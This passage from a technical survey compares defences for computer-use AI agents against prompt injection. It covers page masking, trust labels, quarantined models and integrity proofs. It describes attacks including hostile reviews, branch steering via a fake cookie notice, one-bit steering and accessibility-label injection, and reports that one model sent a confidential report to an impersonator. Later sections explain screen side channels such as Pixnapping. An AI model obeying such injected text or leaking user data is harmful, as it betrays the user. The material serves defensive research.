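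|---|---|---|---|
| Booking.com | 78.4% | 15.8% | 5.8% |
| Reddit | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| GitLab | 72.4% | 19.2% | 8.5% |

These percentages are shares of all the types that either the model or people marked as untrusted. The model therefore missed about 7% of the types that people considered untrusted on Booking.com (5.8 / (78.4 + 5.8)) and about 11% on GitLab. Booking.com was difficult because many of its class names are meaningless strings such as "ss133neaa".

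Nikolić and colleagues also tested the effect of a single wrong label. They deliberately labelled GitLab's issue description as trusted and put the attacks there. The attacks succeeded 6% of the time, compared with 0% with correct labels and 17% with no defence. When the only defence was a prompt warning the agent about injections, they succeeded 8% of the time, which is indistinguishable from 6% in a test this small. Once the hostile text was visible, the masking seems to have added little, leaving the agent dependent on the model's own resistance to injections.

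### Labels derived down the page tree

Prismata needs no site-specific rules because it labels each page while the agent is using it. For every button, link or form field, it takes the path from the root of the DOM down to that element, which Villa and Tan call the critical path, and ignores the rest of the page.

Two checks use the path. In one, called the action gate, a model receives the user's task and the path and decides whether the task requires that control. In the other, a model labels the elements along the path one at a time, starting from the root, without seeing anything further down. If it reaches a heading such as "Reviews" or a class such as "review-card", it can label that element as users' content. Everything beneath that element inherits the label, and the model reads no further.

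This second check follows Biba's rule against reading data of lower integrity, and no element can have a higher trust level than its parent. Prismata then gives each element e the more restrictive of the two results:

cap(e) = min(cap_gate(e), cap_Biba(e)).

An attacker who wants the agent to use a particular control therefore has to defeat both checks. There are three cases:

1. **The hostile text is not on the path to the control.** The path to the Buy button runs through the product panel, not the review. The action gate never receives the review, so the review can't affect its decision about the button.
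2. **The text is on the path, but a cue comes first.** A Reply button inside the review might have the reviewer's chosen name in an element above it. If "review-card" comes before the name, Prismata sets the label before the model reads the name.
3. **The text is on the path, and no cue comes first.** Both checks may read the hostile text before they decide, so it can influence them. The label may still be correct, but the design doesn't guarantee it.

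To find out how common the third case is, Villa and Tan collected 5,664 pages, half from popular sites and half from recordings of people's tasks. They counted 90,408 paths to untrusted content. Only 1,086 of these (1.2%) had a control beneath the untrusted content, and in 94 of those (0.1% of the total) no cue came first. In 79 of the 94, the control was an ordinary link, and following a link should not change anything on a well-built site; the other 15 involved buttons and other controls.

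The 0.1% is a share of paths, and a page can have many. If the 94 paths were all on different pages, they would affect 1.7% of pages. Language models did the counting and judged whether a cue came first, although the researchers had adjusted the prompt for identifying untrusted content against pages they checked by hand.

A separate test compared Prismata's labels with an expert's on 20 pages from five test sites. The expert needed about an hour per page. With each of six models, the expert would also have allowed more than 93% of the elements Prismata made available to the agent. This share was highest with GPT-5.4-nano, at 98.7%, but Prismata then withheld about 17% of the elements the expert would have allowed. At that rate of agreement, a page with 200 available elements would still have two or three that the expert would have withheld. None of the 20 pages contained an attack.

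The three cases concern which controls the agent may use, not what it reads. If a task requires reviews, Prismata leaves them visible as read-only text, so the agent reads any injection in them.

### Revealing only what is known to be trusted

Untrusted Content Masking and Secure-CUA leave everything visible except what a rule identifies as untrusted. SA-CUA covers the whole content area and reveals only what a rule identifies as trusted. The difference matters most when a rule is missing or out of date, because untrusted content may then stay visible under the first approach but covered under SA-CUA.

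Suppose the shop redesigns its site and renames the classes for reviews and buttons. A rule that masks reviews by their old class no longer matches anything, so the review appears in the agent's screenshot and nobody notices. A rule that reveals buttons by their old class also fails, but the Buy button disappears and the agent gets stuck, which is safe and easy to notice.

SA-CUA's rules apply to the accessibility tree, so they can also cover desktop programs such as the mail program on the example screen. A language model proposes the rules in four steps:

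1. It receives only the site's name and category, and describes who runs the site and where users can add content.
2. It receives the tree with all names and text replaced by their lengths, and proposes rules. One might trust everything inside a navigation bar with a particular class.
3. It receives a count of the elements that each rule covers, and revises the rules.
4. It reads the actual text under each rule and checks whether the site's operator wrote all of it. It can delete rules in this step but cannot add any.

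SA-CUA then applies some fixed checks. It drops any rule that would reveal more than half of a page's elements, unless the rule is meant for the whole page. It also hides a trusted element if the same text appears in an untrusted one, since a site may repeat a user's words in its own headings.

In the test described below, rules proposed by GPT-5.6-Luna left six untrusted pieces of free text visible without the fourth step and none with it. Seip and colleagues consider this step safe against manipulation because it can only remove trust. However, hostile text could presumably lead the model to keep a bad rule that it would otherwise have deleted. Some untrusted text would then remain visible, though no more than without the step.

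Rules also have to fit the type of page. SA-CUA reuses a forum post's rules for other posts on the same site, but not for the page that lists the posts. When the researchers applied rules from a different type of page, 4.8% of untrusted free-text elements became visible, compared with none when the rules came from another page of the same type.

### A test on 20,744 elements

Seip and colleagues hand-labelled 160 screen captures from 18 web domains and 13 desktop applications. The captures contained 20,744 visible elements, 12,229 trusted and 8,515 untrusted. Of the untrusted elements, 2,048 were items such as dates and counts, with too little capacity to carry an injection. The other 6,467 could contain free text.

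They ran SA-CUA and the automatic version of Untrusted Content Masking with the same two models. The table covers the 115 web captures, because Untrusted Content Masking works only in a browser:

| Method and model | Untrusted free text left visible | Trusted elements hidden |
|---|---|---|
| SA-CUA, Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 76.9% |
| SA-CUA, GPT-5.6-Luna | 0% | 56.3% |
| Untrusted Content Masking, Qwen3.8-27B | 44.1% | 5.2% |
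| Untrusted Content Masking, GPT-5.6-Luna | 36.7% | 4.7% |

SA-CUA also left no untrusted free text visible in the desktop applications. Across all 160 captures, it hid 76.8% of trusted elements with Qwen3.8-27B and 61.8% with GPT-5.6-Luna.

Zero errors among 6,467 elements is a very good result, but elements on the same screen share the same rules, so the number of screens better indicates how certain the result is. Even if the 160 captures were independent, errors could still occur on nearly 2% of screens. Many of the captures come from the same few sites, which makes the result less certain still.

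Hiding more than half of a page's legitimate elements is a serious drawback because the agent may not find the button it needs, although SA-CUA lets it ask for some hidden controls. The stronger model hid fewer trusted elements without revealing any untrusted free text, so better models may reduce this problem.

### Why the two sets of results differ

Nikolić and colleagues reported that their method missed at most about 11% of untrusted types, but Seip and colleagues found that it missed 37% to 44% of untrusted free text. Both results can be right because the two tests differ in several ways.

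The largest difference may be whether they count types of element or individual elements. Suppose a page has ten types of untrusted element, nine that appear once each and a tenth, comment text, that appears 41 times. A method that misses only the comments misses one type in ten, but 41 of the 50 elements. Nikolić and colleagues also counted a match when the model marked the parent or child of an element that people had marked.

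Seip and colleagues also define untrusted content more broadly, as anything an outsider can influence rather than only what the owner can't vouch for. This helps explain why Untrusted Content Masking left about 94% of the low-capacity elements visible in their test, since its instructions tell the model not to mark scores and counts that the site calculates. The broader definition probably also explains some of the missed free text, but the published figures don't show how much.

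The later test also used two other models and many more sites, including Wikipedia, Amazon and Stack Overflow, whereas the original used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three sites. The developers of a competing system ran the later test on pages they had labelled themselves, so an independent comparison would be valuable. Neither test measured how accurately site owners would label their own pages, although the security guarantees of Untrusted Content Masking depend on those labels.

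The share of individual elements is the more useful figure for an agent's safety, because an attacker needs only one visible place to write. Missing even 7% or 11% of types is too much if one of them is review text.

### Defects of accessibility trees

SA-CUA's cautious default is partly a response to errors in the accessibility tree. Seip and colleagues found several kinds:

- **Missing content.** A page can hide a visible element from the tree. Booking.com and Amazon hide the price shown on the screen and put a copy for screen readers in a collapsed element beside it.
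- **Wrong positions.** One menu item on Booking.com has a size of 2 by 1 pixels in the tree. The office program LibreOffice reports its controls too high by exactly the height of its menu bar.
- **Wrong parents.** A page can move an element to a different branch of the tree. On Amazon, a grid of products appears beneath a legal disclaimer.

A misplaced element can be dangerous if trust passes from parent to child, because a rule that trusts the disclaimer would also reveal the products, including any text written by sellers. SA-CUA passes trust to a child only if it lies within its parent's area on the screen. It also corrects the positions of LibreOffice's elements and masks anything visible that has no element in the tree.

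Attackers can also write to the accessibility tree. Seip and colleagues cite an attack that puts text in accessibility labels, which an agent may read even though they don't appear on the screen. Masking only the screenshot would leave this text in place, so Secure-CUA also hides masked elements in the tree, clears their labels and removes any leftover elements that repeat their text.

Hostile programs are harder to handle. SA-CUA assumes that attackers control only content such as posts, listings and emails. If the utility on the example screen reported nothing to the accessibility tree, software that used the tree to decide which areas to reveal might reveal the Buy button's area with the utility's words on top of it. Window attribution from the compositor would help in this case.

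The chat banner is a problem even without a hostile program, because SA-CUA trusts the operating system's own interface and might reveal the banner along with it. The researchers turned off notification banners on their test machines.

### When an honest site is compromised

All four systems assume that the site works as its owner intended. Cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a site to run the attacker's code as if it were part of the page, is a common way to break this assumption. Nikolić and colleagues and Villa and Tan explicitly leave defending against such attacks to the site. Seip and colleagues exclude attacks on trusted sites, and Choudhary and colleagues trust the application's own interface.

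If attackers could run code in the shop's page, they could remove the owner's label from the review. Rules stored outside the site would not help much, because they identify elements by names that the page supplies. The attackers' code could give the review the same class as the navigation bar, and SA-CUA would then probably reveal it. In Prismata, the code could remove the "review-card" class that indicates to the model what comes next.

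An attacker who took over the shop's server could do all this to every customer, and could also change the payee behind a genuine Buy button. Chrome's origin lists would still limit the damage the attacker could do to other sites, because the lists depend on a site's address, not the content of its pages.

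## How labels constrain an agent and what they cost

A label has no effect until software acts on it. Suppose every label on the example screen is correct, so the agent's software can tell the customer review from the shop's price and Buy button. The user wants the product only if the reviews are decent, so the agent needs information from the review. Hiding the review completely makes the task impossible, while showing it to the agent brings back the risk of injection.

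Most of the systems from 2026 deal with this by splitting the work between two models. A privileged model chooses the actions and receives only trusted content. A quarantined model reads untrusted content but cannot act, and it returns only restricted answers.

### Masks, restricted answers and blocked clicks

In Untrusted Content Masking, the privileged model receives a numbered box in place of each review and can submit questions about the review. Each answer must be yes or no, a whole number, a decimal number, a date, or one option from a list of at most ten. Nikolić and colleagues allow only five questions per box. A sentence in a hostile review, such as "log in again at this address", can't reach the privileged model through these answers.

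For the shopping task, the agent could ask the quarantined model to rate how favourable each review is on a scale from 1 to 5. It would send each review in a separate query, so a hostile review can distort only its own score. With 20 reviews, one false score can move the average by at most 4/20 = 0.2. Someone who wrote ten of the reviews could move it by up to two points, but that many fake reviews would mislead people too.

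An agent might also click on something it can't read. SA-CUA blocks clicks on masked parts of the screen and typing into masked fields, but it always allows scrolling. If the agent needs a hidden control, such as a message box, it can ask the software to reveal it. It can also ask for inbox rows from a trusted contact, but the software then reveals only the sender's name.

The other systems are less strict about clicks. Untrusted Content Masking lets the agent click a box that serves as a link or button. Secure-CUA allows a click in a masked region if the agent has asked about that region in the same step.

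Prismata leaves untrusted content visible as read-only text if the task requires it. Its software removes other untrusted content and rejects any action that an element's label doesn't allow. Choudhary and colleagues object that an injection in a visible review could still steer the agent to any control that the task permits.

### Copying a review into the Description field

Some tasks also require the agent to copy untrusted text exactly. In the earlier example from Choudhary and colleagues, the agent has to copy a customer review into a product's Description field while ignoring both a misleading advertisement on the same page and a request in the review to use the Title field.

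Secure-CUA would handle the task like this:

1. A browser extension covers the review and the advertisement with numbered black boxes. A tag on each box gives the kind of element and the approximate length of its text.
2. The privileged model reads the owner's instruction and the masked page, and writes a short program for the next action. The program fetches the exact text of box 7, for example, and types it into the Description field.
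3. The software checks the program, which can no longer change. Only then does the quarantined model read box 7. It receives the program's question but not the owner's instruction.
4. The program receives a reference to the text instead of the text itself. It can pass the reference on as something to type, but it can't use the text to choose a field.
5. A third model finds the Description field on the masked page. It receives a description of the field but not the review.
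6. The software checks that the chosen spot is an editable field and that the page hasn't changed. It then inserts the review.

The sentence about the Title field ends up in the Description as ordinary text. Secure-CUA masks the Description in later screenshots because it now contains a reviewer's words. Other agents may not know where the text came from. Untrusted Content Masking treats official product descriptions as trusted, so an agent using it could later read the reviewer's sentence as the shop's own.

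### Two integrity requirements

Choudhary and colleagues define two guarantees that Secure-CUA must provide. In the simplified notation here, T is the trusted part of the screen and X is the untrusted part. As before, U is the user's instruction and H is the agent's history.

The first requirement, generation integrity, concerns the choice of action:

Generate(U, H, (T, X)) = f(T, e(X)) for every possible X.

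The function e determines what information the system takes from the untrusted content, and f determines how that information may affect the action. In the example, e(X) is the text of the review, v, and f always produces the action Type("Description field", v). If the review were different, the agent would type different text, but it would still type it into the same field.

If e could pass on all of X and f could let any instructions in it determine the result, the equation would barely constrain the agent. The system must therefore fix both functions using trusted information before it reads X. Choudhary and colleagues call this bounded endorsement. Endorsement is a controlled step that lets a value from an untrusted source influence a trusted decision.

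The second requirement, grounding integrity, concerns the click. If the action a refers to an object d, such as the Description field, then

Target[Ground(a, (T, X))] = Target[Ground(a, T)] = d for every possible X.

The agent's clicks and keystrokes must reach the object it intended, whatever the untrusted content shows. An agent that correctly decides to use the Description field but types into the Title field meets the first requirement but violates the second.

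If both requirements hold at every step and the software blocks all other commands, untrusted content can influence the whole run only in the permitted ways. Choudhary and colleagues prove this by induction over the steps. The proof assumes complete labels, correct software and a third model that finds the right field. The Title field is also editable, so the check in step 6 wouldn't catch it if that model chose Title by mistake.

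The requirements also don't guarantee that the quarantined model's answers are true. Suppose the program clicks Buy if the model classifies a review as positive. A review that causes a wrong classification can then trigger the purchase. This counts as permitted influence because the program was written in advance to act on the model's answer.

### CaMeL-CUA's plan made in advance

In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) keep the privileged model from seeing the screen. In their system, CaMeL-CUA, this model receives only the user's request and writes a program for the entire task. Quarantined models describe the screen, find buttons and answer yes-or-no questions while the program runs. An injection can't add a step because the privileged model finishes the program before any hostile content appears.

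The plan must therefore cover screens that its author never sees. It may need to check whether a browser is already open or a cookie notice is in the way, and include instructions for each case. The plans averaged 213 lines of code and about 40 branches. An earlier version of the method, for agents that use ready-made functions such as "send_email", needed only 52 lines and about four branches.

A plan can allow for a cookie notice, but it can't include a fact the agent hasn't discovered yet. Seip and colleagues tested CaMeL-CUA with two different planning models on tasks such as installing software. When the user's instruction included the exact value needed, such as a package name and version, CaMeL-CUA completed 37% of tasks with one planner and 64% with the other. When the value appeared only in a forum thread, a document or a chat, it completed 2% and 0%. In another task, the agent had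 to send a sales report to a colleague, but its plan contained a guessed file name that didn't exist.

Attackers can still manipulate an agent that follows a fixed plan. Foerster and colleagues describe an attack they call branch steering, in which false information on the screen makes the agent follow one of the plan's legitimate branches. They put a fake cookie notice in an advertisement. The plan already had a step for dismissing such notices, so the agent clicked the fake one and went to the attacker's site.

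Choudhary and colleagues attacked a plan to upvote a particular forum post. A hostile notice on the page made the quarantined model return the position of a different post's downvote button. The attack worked in four of five runs. It did not change the plan, so it violated only grounding integrity.

### Why one bit can be enough

Restricted answers prevent an attacker from sending instructions to the privileged model, but Seip and colleagues argue that a single false bit can steer it. Nikolić and colleagues found an example in their own system. A user asks an agent to invite Marko to a project called "dotfiles". The project names are masked, so the agent asks about each one in turn, "Is this project name dotfiles?", and opens the first one that gets a yes.

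An attacker could give a project a name that tricks the quarantined model into answering yes. The agent would then invite Marko to the wrong project. Restricting the type of answer doesn't prevent this, because a false yes looks the same as a true one.

Nikolić and colleagues point out that the attacker would have to anticipate the task and fit the deception into a project name. They suggest asking about all the candidates at once and treating more than one yes as a sign of tampering.

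SA-CUA goes further by refusing yes-or-no questions and hiding the answers to other questions from the privileged model at first. The model can pass a hidden answer to the user, but it must endorse the answer before acting on it.

### Endorsement against an independent source

SA-CUA endorses a value from the page only if software finds that it matches an expected value from a trusted source. The component that works out the expected value never receives the value from the page, so an attacker can cause a mismatch but can't get an arbitrary value accepted.

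Asking a second model whether the value looks right would be less safe, because the value could contain text that persuades the model to approve it. Seip and colleagues give the example of a package whose name begins "this-is-the-right-package".

The expected value can come from the user's instruction, a contact book, the privileged model's own knowledge or an approved website. In one test, the user wanted to install vim-commentary, a text editor add-on, from a link in a Reddit thread. The owner's name in the thread was "tpepe", which didn't match "tpope", the name from the privileged model's own knowledge. A GitHub search confirmed "tpope", and the agent installed the genuine add-on.

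Endorsement works only if an independent source exists. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to send $100 to a supermarket, but the account number appears only among the past transactions on the untrusted page. An unprotected agent completes the task, while SA-CUA fails because it has nothing to check the number against. SA-CUA also returns vague requests, such as "follow the instructions on screen", to the user because they give it no basis for endorsing anything.

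The independent source may itself be open to manipulation. Anyone can publish on GitHub, but Seip and colleagues treat it as an authority because some of their tasks would otherwise be impossible.

SA-CUA also doesn't apply the one-bit argument consistently. The privileged model can list several acceptable packages and let the page's content determine which one is used, which is fairly safe because the model would accept any of them. The shortcut for harmless content is harder to justify. It shows the model ratings, prices and dates even if outsiders can influence them, and a false rating can steer a purchase just as a false yes can. Without the shortcut, SA-CUA might be unable to do the shopping task at all. Even with it, the agent can't act on opinions in the text of the reviews, though it may see the product's star rating.

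### Task success in separate tests

The evaluations of these systems define success differently and use different tasks and models, so their percentages can't be compared directly.

Choudhary and colleagues tested Secure-CUA on 400 tasks from WebArena, a collection of test websites. They ran each task five times with each of three models. Secure-CUA completed 53.55% of the runs, compared with 55.12% for an unprotected agent and 13.17% for CaMeL-CUA.

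The average loss was small, but results varied widely between models. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, Secure-CUA did better than the unprotected agent on all four sites, by 20.4 percentage points on the shop's administration pages and 6.2 on GitLab. The other two models must therefore have lost more than 5.6 points on average. The largest loss was 13.4 points, for Claude Opus 5 on one site. Masking may have helped Gemini by removing clutter from crowded pages.

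The tests used the handwritten rules described earlier and contained no attacks, so they measure only how much useful work Secure-CUA can do. The claim that it is secure depends on the proof and the proof's assumptions.

**SA-CUA.** Seip and colleagues did test their system against attacks, using 185 tasks in three groups. In the first group, the agent could do its work without reading the injection. In the second, the injection presented a harmful action as a necessary step of the task. In the third, it replaced a value that the agent needed, such as an email address. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, first with Qwen3.8-27B as the privileged model and then with GPT-5.6-Luna:

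| Task set | Unprotected | CaMeL-CUA | SA-CUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidable injection (42 tasks) | 81.7 / 97.6 | 61.1 / 73.8 | 88.9 / 100 |
| Injection posing as a necessary step (65) | 95.4 / 98.5 | 18.5 / 27.7 | 86.2 / 81.5 |
| Replaced value (78) | 53.4 / 60.3 | 18.8 / 29.5 | 50.9 / 69.2 |
| OSWorld, no attack (36) | 58.3 / 58.3 | 8.3 / 8.3 | 30.6 / 38.9 |
| Test websites for Untrusted Content Masking, no attack (99) | 90.9 / 91.9 | 9.1 / 19.2 | 50.5 / 49.5 |

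No attack succeeded against SA-CUA or CaMeL-CUA. Against the unprotected agent, attacks succeeded on 5% to 7% of tasks in the first group and 38% to 46% in the other two.

SA-CUA's main weakness is its performance on ordinary tasks with no attacker. The 36 tasks from OSWorld, a collection of desktop tasks, are a small sample, but the 99 website tasks show a similar loss. Many tasks failed because the agent ran out of turns before it found a masked control. SA-CUA did especially badly with email in Thunderbird, where it completed 8% of the replaced-value tasks with Qwen and 36% with GPT-5.6-Luna.

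The results for the second group also depend on some help from the user, because the researchers gave SA-CUA more precise instructions after it rejected the vaguest ones.

In another test with Qwen, Seip and colleagues removed endorsement and click blocking and let the privileged model see the restricted answers. Attacks then succeeded on 1.5% of tasks in the second group and 3.8% in the third, about four tasks in total. Masking alone therefore stopped nearly all these attacks. An attacker who knew that the model would trust restricted answers might succeed more often.

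Without endorsement, completion in the first group fell from 92.9% to 69.0%, partly because the agent could no longer reveal controls such as comment boxes. Completion in the second group rose from 80.0% to 98.5% without endorsement.

Nikolić and colleagues tested Untrusted Content Masking on 100 tasks across ten websites they had built, and half the tasks required untrusted content. Their protected agents completed about as many tasks as unprotected ones. On 99 of the same tasks, SA-CUA reduced completions by more than 40%. This suggests that its stricter rules prevent agents from completing more tasks, although the two evaluations also used different models and software.

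On GitLab, the agents solved most of 41 kinds of task. They couldn't solve tasks that required free text, such as naming a project's top contributors. A fallback let the quarantined model return text if the user approved it. This restored the lost performance but also brought back approval prompts, which people may accept without reading.

Villa and colleagues report that Prismata reduced the average success rate of attacks from 85.5% to 0.7% in their main tests. Without attacks, the agent's task completion rate fell only from 29.9% to 26.6%, but the agent failed most tasks even without Prismata.

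Foerster and colleagues report better results for CaMeL-CUA than the two later evaluations do. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 reading the screen, CaMeL-CUA completed 62 of 109 OSWorld tasks (57%) within five attempts and 31 (28%) on the first. The 109 tasks appear to be those that Claude had already solved without protection. The five-attempt figure is useful only if something can identify the successful attempt. Even then, a failed attempt may already have changed a file or sent a message.

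CaMeL-CUA completed 15.0% of 339 tasks on the first attempt in a broader test with a smaller model, UI-TARS. This rate is much closer to the later results.

### Tokens, money and time

The extra models and checks also cost money and time. The published figures measure different things:

| System | Compared with an unprotected agent | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted Content Masking | 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost | Median price per task on ten test websites |
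| Secure-CUA | 1.1 times the tokens, about 3 times the time | Average over 400 WebArena tasks |
| SA-CUA | 7.5 times the tokens, or 4.2 times with caching | Successful runs with GPT-5.6-Luna |
| CaMeL-CUA | 1.88 times the tokens | OSWorld tests by Foerster and colleagues |

Developers usually pay by the token, a piece of text or an image that a model processes. About 73% of the tokens used by SA-CUA's privileged model come from fixed instructions that explain how to ask questions and endorse values. Caching lowers the cost of repeating these instructions. A model trained to work with masked screens might need shorter ones.

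SA-CUA must also generate labelling rules for each new type of page, which takes about 59,000 tokens on average. Later tasks can reuse the rules, so this overhead matters less for sites that an agent visits often.

About 15% of the tasks were cheaper with Untrusted Content Masking, probably because the agents had less irrelevant material to look through.

CaMeL-CUA's token use is harder to interpret. Choudhary and colleagues found that it used about half as many tokens as an unprotected agent, while Seip and colleagues found that it used about a fifth as many. Seip and colleagues counted only successful runs, and CaMeL-CUA's successes came from a few tasks. Low average token use is also less attractive in an agent that fails most of its tasks.

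Secure-CUA took an average of 426 seconds per task, compared with about 141 for the unprotected agent. Someone waiting for an answer would notice the difference, but it might not matter for overnight work. The delay also gives the page more time to change between the screenshot and the click, so Secure-CUA checks the page again just before acting. Choudhary and colleagues expect asking several questions at the same time to make it faster.

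### The case for relying on the model

The most capable models may now resist injections well enough that these restrictions seem unnecessary. Seip and colleagues chose ten attack tasks they considered hard and ran them on Claude Opus 5 through Anthropic's computer-use service, with its default safety classifiers. The model resisted all ten attacks and completed all ten of the users' tasks.

Claude Sonnet 5 completed eight tasks, and two attacks on it succeeded. In both attacks, it sent a confidential sales report to someone impersonating the user's colleague.

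The Opus 5 result supports a reasonable case against masking. An agent that resists injections on its own needs no labels and can read reviews as a person would. Masking slows the agent down or makes tasks fail even on pages that contain no attack, which are most pages. It may also hurt stronger models more, as the 13.4-point drop for Opus 5 suggests.

The ten tasks show that Opus 5 can handle some difficult attacks without refusing the user's work, but they are too few to establish a low failure rate. If such attacks succeeded 20% of the time, Opus 5 would still have a 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11% chance of resisting all ten. Solving (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05 gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about 26% for the attack success rate. By the same calculation, Opus 5's true completion rate on such tasks could be as low as 74%.

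Even these limits hold only if the ten tasks are a random sample of the attacks an agent will meet. But the researchers chose the tasks, and a real attacker could keep trying different wording until something worked. The sample is also too small to show that Opus 5 is safer than Sonnet 5, since a difference between zero and two successful attacks could easily be chance.

Larger tests give stronger evidence for Opus 5. It resisted every attack in the 129 browser scenarios described earlier, which would put the upper limit on the success rate of similar attacks at about 2.3%. But in Gray Swan's broader test, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time. That risk may be acceptable for an agent that compares products, but not for one that can empty a bank account.

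Masking protects against an attack however it is worded, as long as the labels are correct. A developer can also use a resistant model, which can help when a label is wrong. If a labeling mistake left a hostile review visible, for example, the attack would still have to get past a model that resists most injections. Choudhary and colleagues have already combined the two by running Secure-CUA with Opus 5 as its privileged model.

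## What labels and screenshots can leak

An agent could read every label on the example screen correctly, ignore the hostile review and buy the right product, and still have sent a picture of the user's email to the company that runs its model. Origin labels protect integrity, because they tell software who wrote something and therefore how far to trust it. They don't keep anything secret, and content can need one kind of protection without the other:

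| Part of the screen | Could an outsider have written it? | Would the user want to keep it private? |
|---|---|---|
| Product price | No | No |
| Customer review | Yes | No |
| Saved delivery address | No | Yes |
| Email from a stranger | Yes | Probably |

Software that masked everything outsiders had written would cover the public review and leave the delivery address in view.

Private information can leak when the display system lets one program learn about another, or when a screenshot shows more than the agent's task requires. Origin labels can also reveal what the user has open.

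### Signals between cooperating programs

A covert channel lets two programs pass information that the system's rules forbid them to exchange. Suppose a Trojan horse can read confidential files but has no internet connection, while an accomplice program at the PUBLIC level has one. They can't send each other messages, but they share a screen, and the Trojan horse may be able to cause small changes there that the accomplice can detect.

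Redraw notices are one such effect. An X server doesn't always store the covered parts of a window, so when they become visible again, it sends the window's program a notice to redraw them. Shapiro and colleagues warn that a program can send signals this way by controlling when its own windows are visible. If the Trojan horse could send ten one-bit signals a second, it could pass on a 128-bit encryption key in about 13 seconds.

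When part of a window is uncovered, the EROS server copies it from the memory it shares with the program, without notifying the program. A program can still detect such a copy by withdrawing the memory, but only once, because the server then ends the program's session.

A program can also learn that another program is active when its own request is delayed in a queue behind the other's. The design rules for EROS therefore forbid the server to queue incoming requests, and they limit the queues of events it sends out. Each operation should also finish in a small, fixed time. Drawing makes this difficult, since a partly covered polygon can take orders of magnitude more work than a line. This is one reason EROS leaves drawing to applications.

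The clipboard was harder to fix. X announces each copy to every program that has asked for such notices, whereas EROS notifies the receiving program only when the user pastes. Even then, the receiver would normally tell the sender which format it wants, and a confidential program must not send even that much to a public one. The sender therefore supplies a converter that cannot communicate with the outside, and the receiver asks the converter for the format it needs. The prototype still let the sender detect when the receiver freed the memory, and the timing could carry a signal.

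Shapiro and colleagues suspected that less information could pass through these channels in EROS than in X, but they did not try to prove it.

Trusted X ran a separate X server for each sensitivity level, so programs at different levels could not signal each other through a shared X server, but they still shared a computer. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* argues that many covert channels come from the way a system divides its resources among levels, and that avoiding them sacrifices some efficiency. It recommends building systems from processors that each handle a single level. Epstein, one of the designers of Trusted X, later compared it with an Australian system that worked roughly this way. The Australian system didn't need the trusted operating system that Trusted X required, but it needed another box for every level, while Trusted X could support any number of levels.

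Covert channels matter mainly after a system has closed the direct routes. Kilpatrick, Salamon and Vance (2003), in *Securing The X Window System With SELinux*, found that any program connected to an ordinary X server could read the state of every object in it and monitor all input. They designed access rules for X but left covert channels for later work. Without such rules, the accomplice doesn't need redraw notices because it can take a screenshot.

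### Guessing which screen an app is showing

A side channel can leak information without any program deliberately sending it. Chen, Qian and Mao (2014), in *Peeking into Your App without Actually Seeing It*, showed that an Android app running in the background could often work out which screen of another app the user had open, such as its login page. It did this without special permissions and without capturing the screen image.

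The leak came from a memory statistic that every app could read. The statistic changed when an app opened a new screen, because the app allocated a large buffer and shared it with the compositor. An attacker who had studied the target app in advance could then use processor time and network activity to help identify the new screen.

In tests of seven popular apps on Samsung Galaxy S3 phones, the attack detected at least 96.5% of screen changes in each app. For six of the apps, its first guess about the new screen was right 83% to 92% of the time. For Amazon's app, it was right only 48% of the time, because nearly every screen links to every other and the app makes few network requests.

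A hostile app that knows which screen the user is on can time other attacks to make them more effective. For example, it can show a fake login page just when the user expects the real one. In a study with ten volunteers, an app that also had camera permission tried to get a picture of a check while the user was photographing it for a bank. It succeeded in 99% of attempts, compared with 83% for the best version without information about screens.

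Isolation between programs did not prevent this leak. Chen and colleagues note that some earlier designers, such as Nitpicker's, had programs draw into their own buffers for security. EROS also uses shared buffers. Whether either system would leak the same way presumably depends on whether it lets programs read each other's memory statistics.

Chen and colleagues considered several fixes. Rounding the statistic would not help much because a full-screen buffer is so large, and removing it would break existing apps. Android could allocate two buffers per app in advance and reuse them, though each would take up several megabytes. The tests ran on Android 4.1 and 4.2, so the success rates are a poor guide to how well the attack would work on a current phone.

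An origin label would not have stopped the background app from guessing the screen. It might have helped with the fake login page, since the compositor could have named the app that drew the page.

### Pixels from another website

Some side channels reveal the picture itself. Modern graphics processors compress images to save memory bandwidth, even without instructions from software. How well an image compresses depends on its content, so the memory traffic needed to display it can reveal something about what it shows. GPU.zip, which researchers disclosed in 2023, used this effect to let a web page read pixels from another site's frame, which the same-origin policy forbids.

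According to the researchers' website, Hertzbleed, the attack works only if a browser loads other sites' frames with the user's login cookies, lets a page apply graphical filters to those frames, and draws them on the graphics processor. Chrome met these conditions, but Firefox and Safari did not. The targeted site must also let other sites embed it in a frame, which most sensitive sites don't allow. Wikipedia did, and the researchers recovered a logged-in visitor's username from it.

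InfoQ (2025) reports that the makers of the affected graphics processors never patched GPU.zip. Browsers have greatly reduced pixel theft in general by restricting frames and cookies. That protection doesn't depend on finding every way to measure the graphics hardware, and researchers keep finding new ones:

- **Power use.** *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025) describes an attack on Chrome that read 1 to 3 pixels per second from changes in processor speed.
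- **Processor caches.** *Pixel Thief* reached 267 bits per second and found earlier browser fixes insufficient.
- **Apple's chips.** *EXAM* (2025) used graphics compression to distinguish black from white pixels on M-series chips, despite recent fixes.

### Pixel theft between Android apps

In 2025, Pixnapping brought the GPU.zip leak to Android, where browsers' restrictions on frames don't apply. According to University of Hawaii West Oahu's *Pixnapping*, the victim must install and run a malicious app. The app needs no special permissions. It only has to draw its own windows and ask Android to open other apps, both basic functions according to Kaspersky's *Pixnapping vulnerability*. It places translucent windows over another app and infers the pixels beneath from the graphics processor's rendering time.

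Researchers demonstrated the Pixnapping attack on Google Pixel 6 through 9 phones and the Samsung Galaxy S25. In many trials, it recovered six-digit login codes from Google Authenticator in under 30 seconds, fast enough to use them before they expired. It also recovered private messages from Signal, even though the app blocks screenshots, according to CyberInsider's *New Pixnapping attack steals Signal messages and 2FA codes from Android devices*.

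Larger areas leaked at about 0.6 to 2.1 pixels per second, according to Particle News' *Researchers unveil Pixnapping Android attack that steals onscreen data in seconds*. At the higher rate, copying a 1080 by 2400 pixel screen would take about two weeks. The attack is therefore a much greater threat to a short code in a predictable place than to a long document.

Google released a partial fix in September 2025, but the researchers found a way around it. Google then planned a fuller patch for December and said it had found no app on Google Play that used the flaw. The December security bulletin from Android (2025) doesn't list the flaw's identifier, even as revised in March 2026. Phone makers publish some fixes in their own bulletins, so the patch may still have been released.

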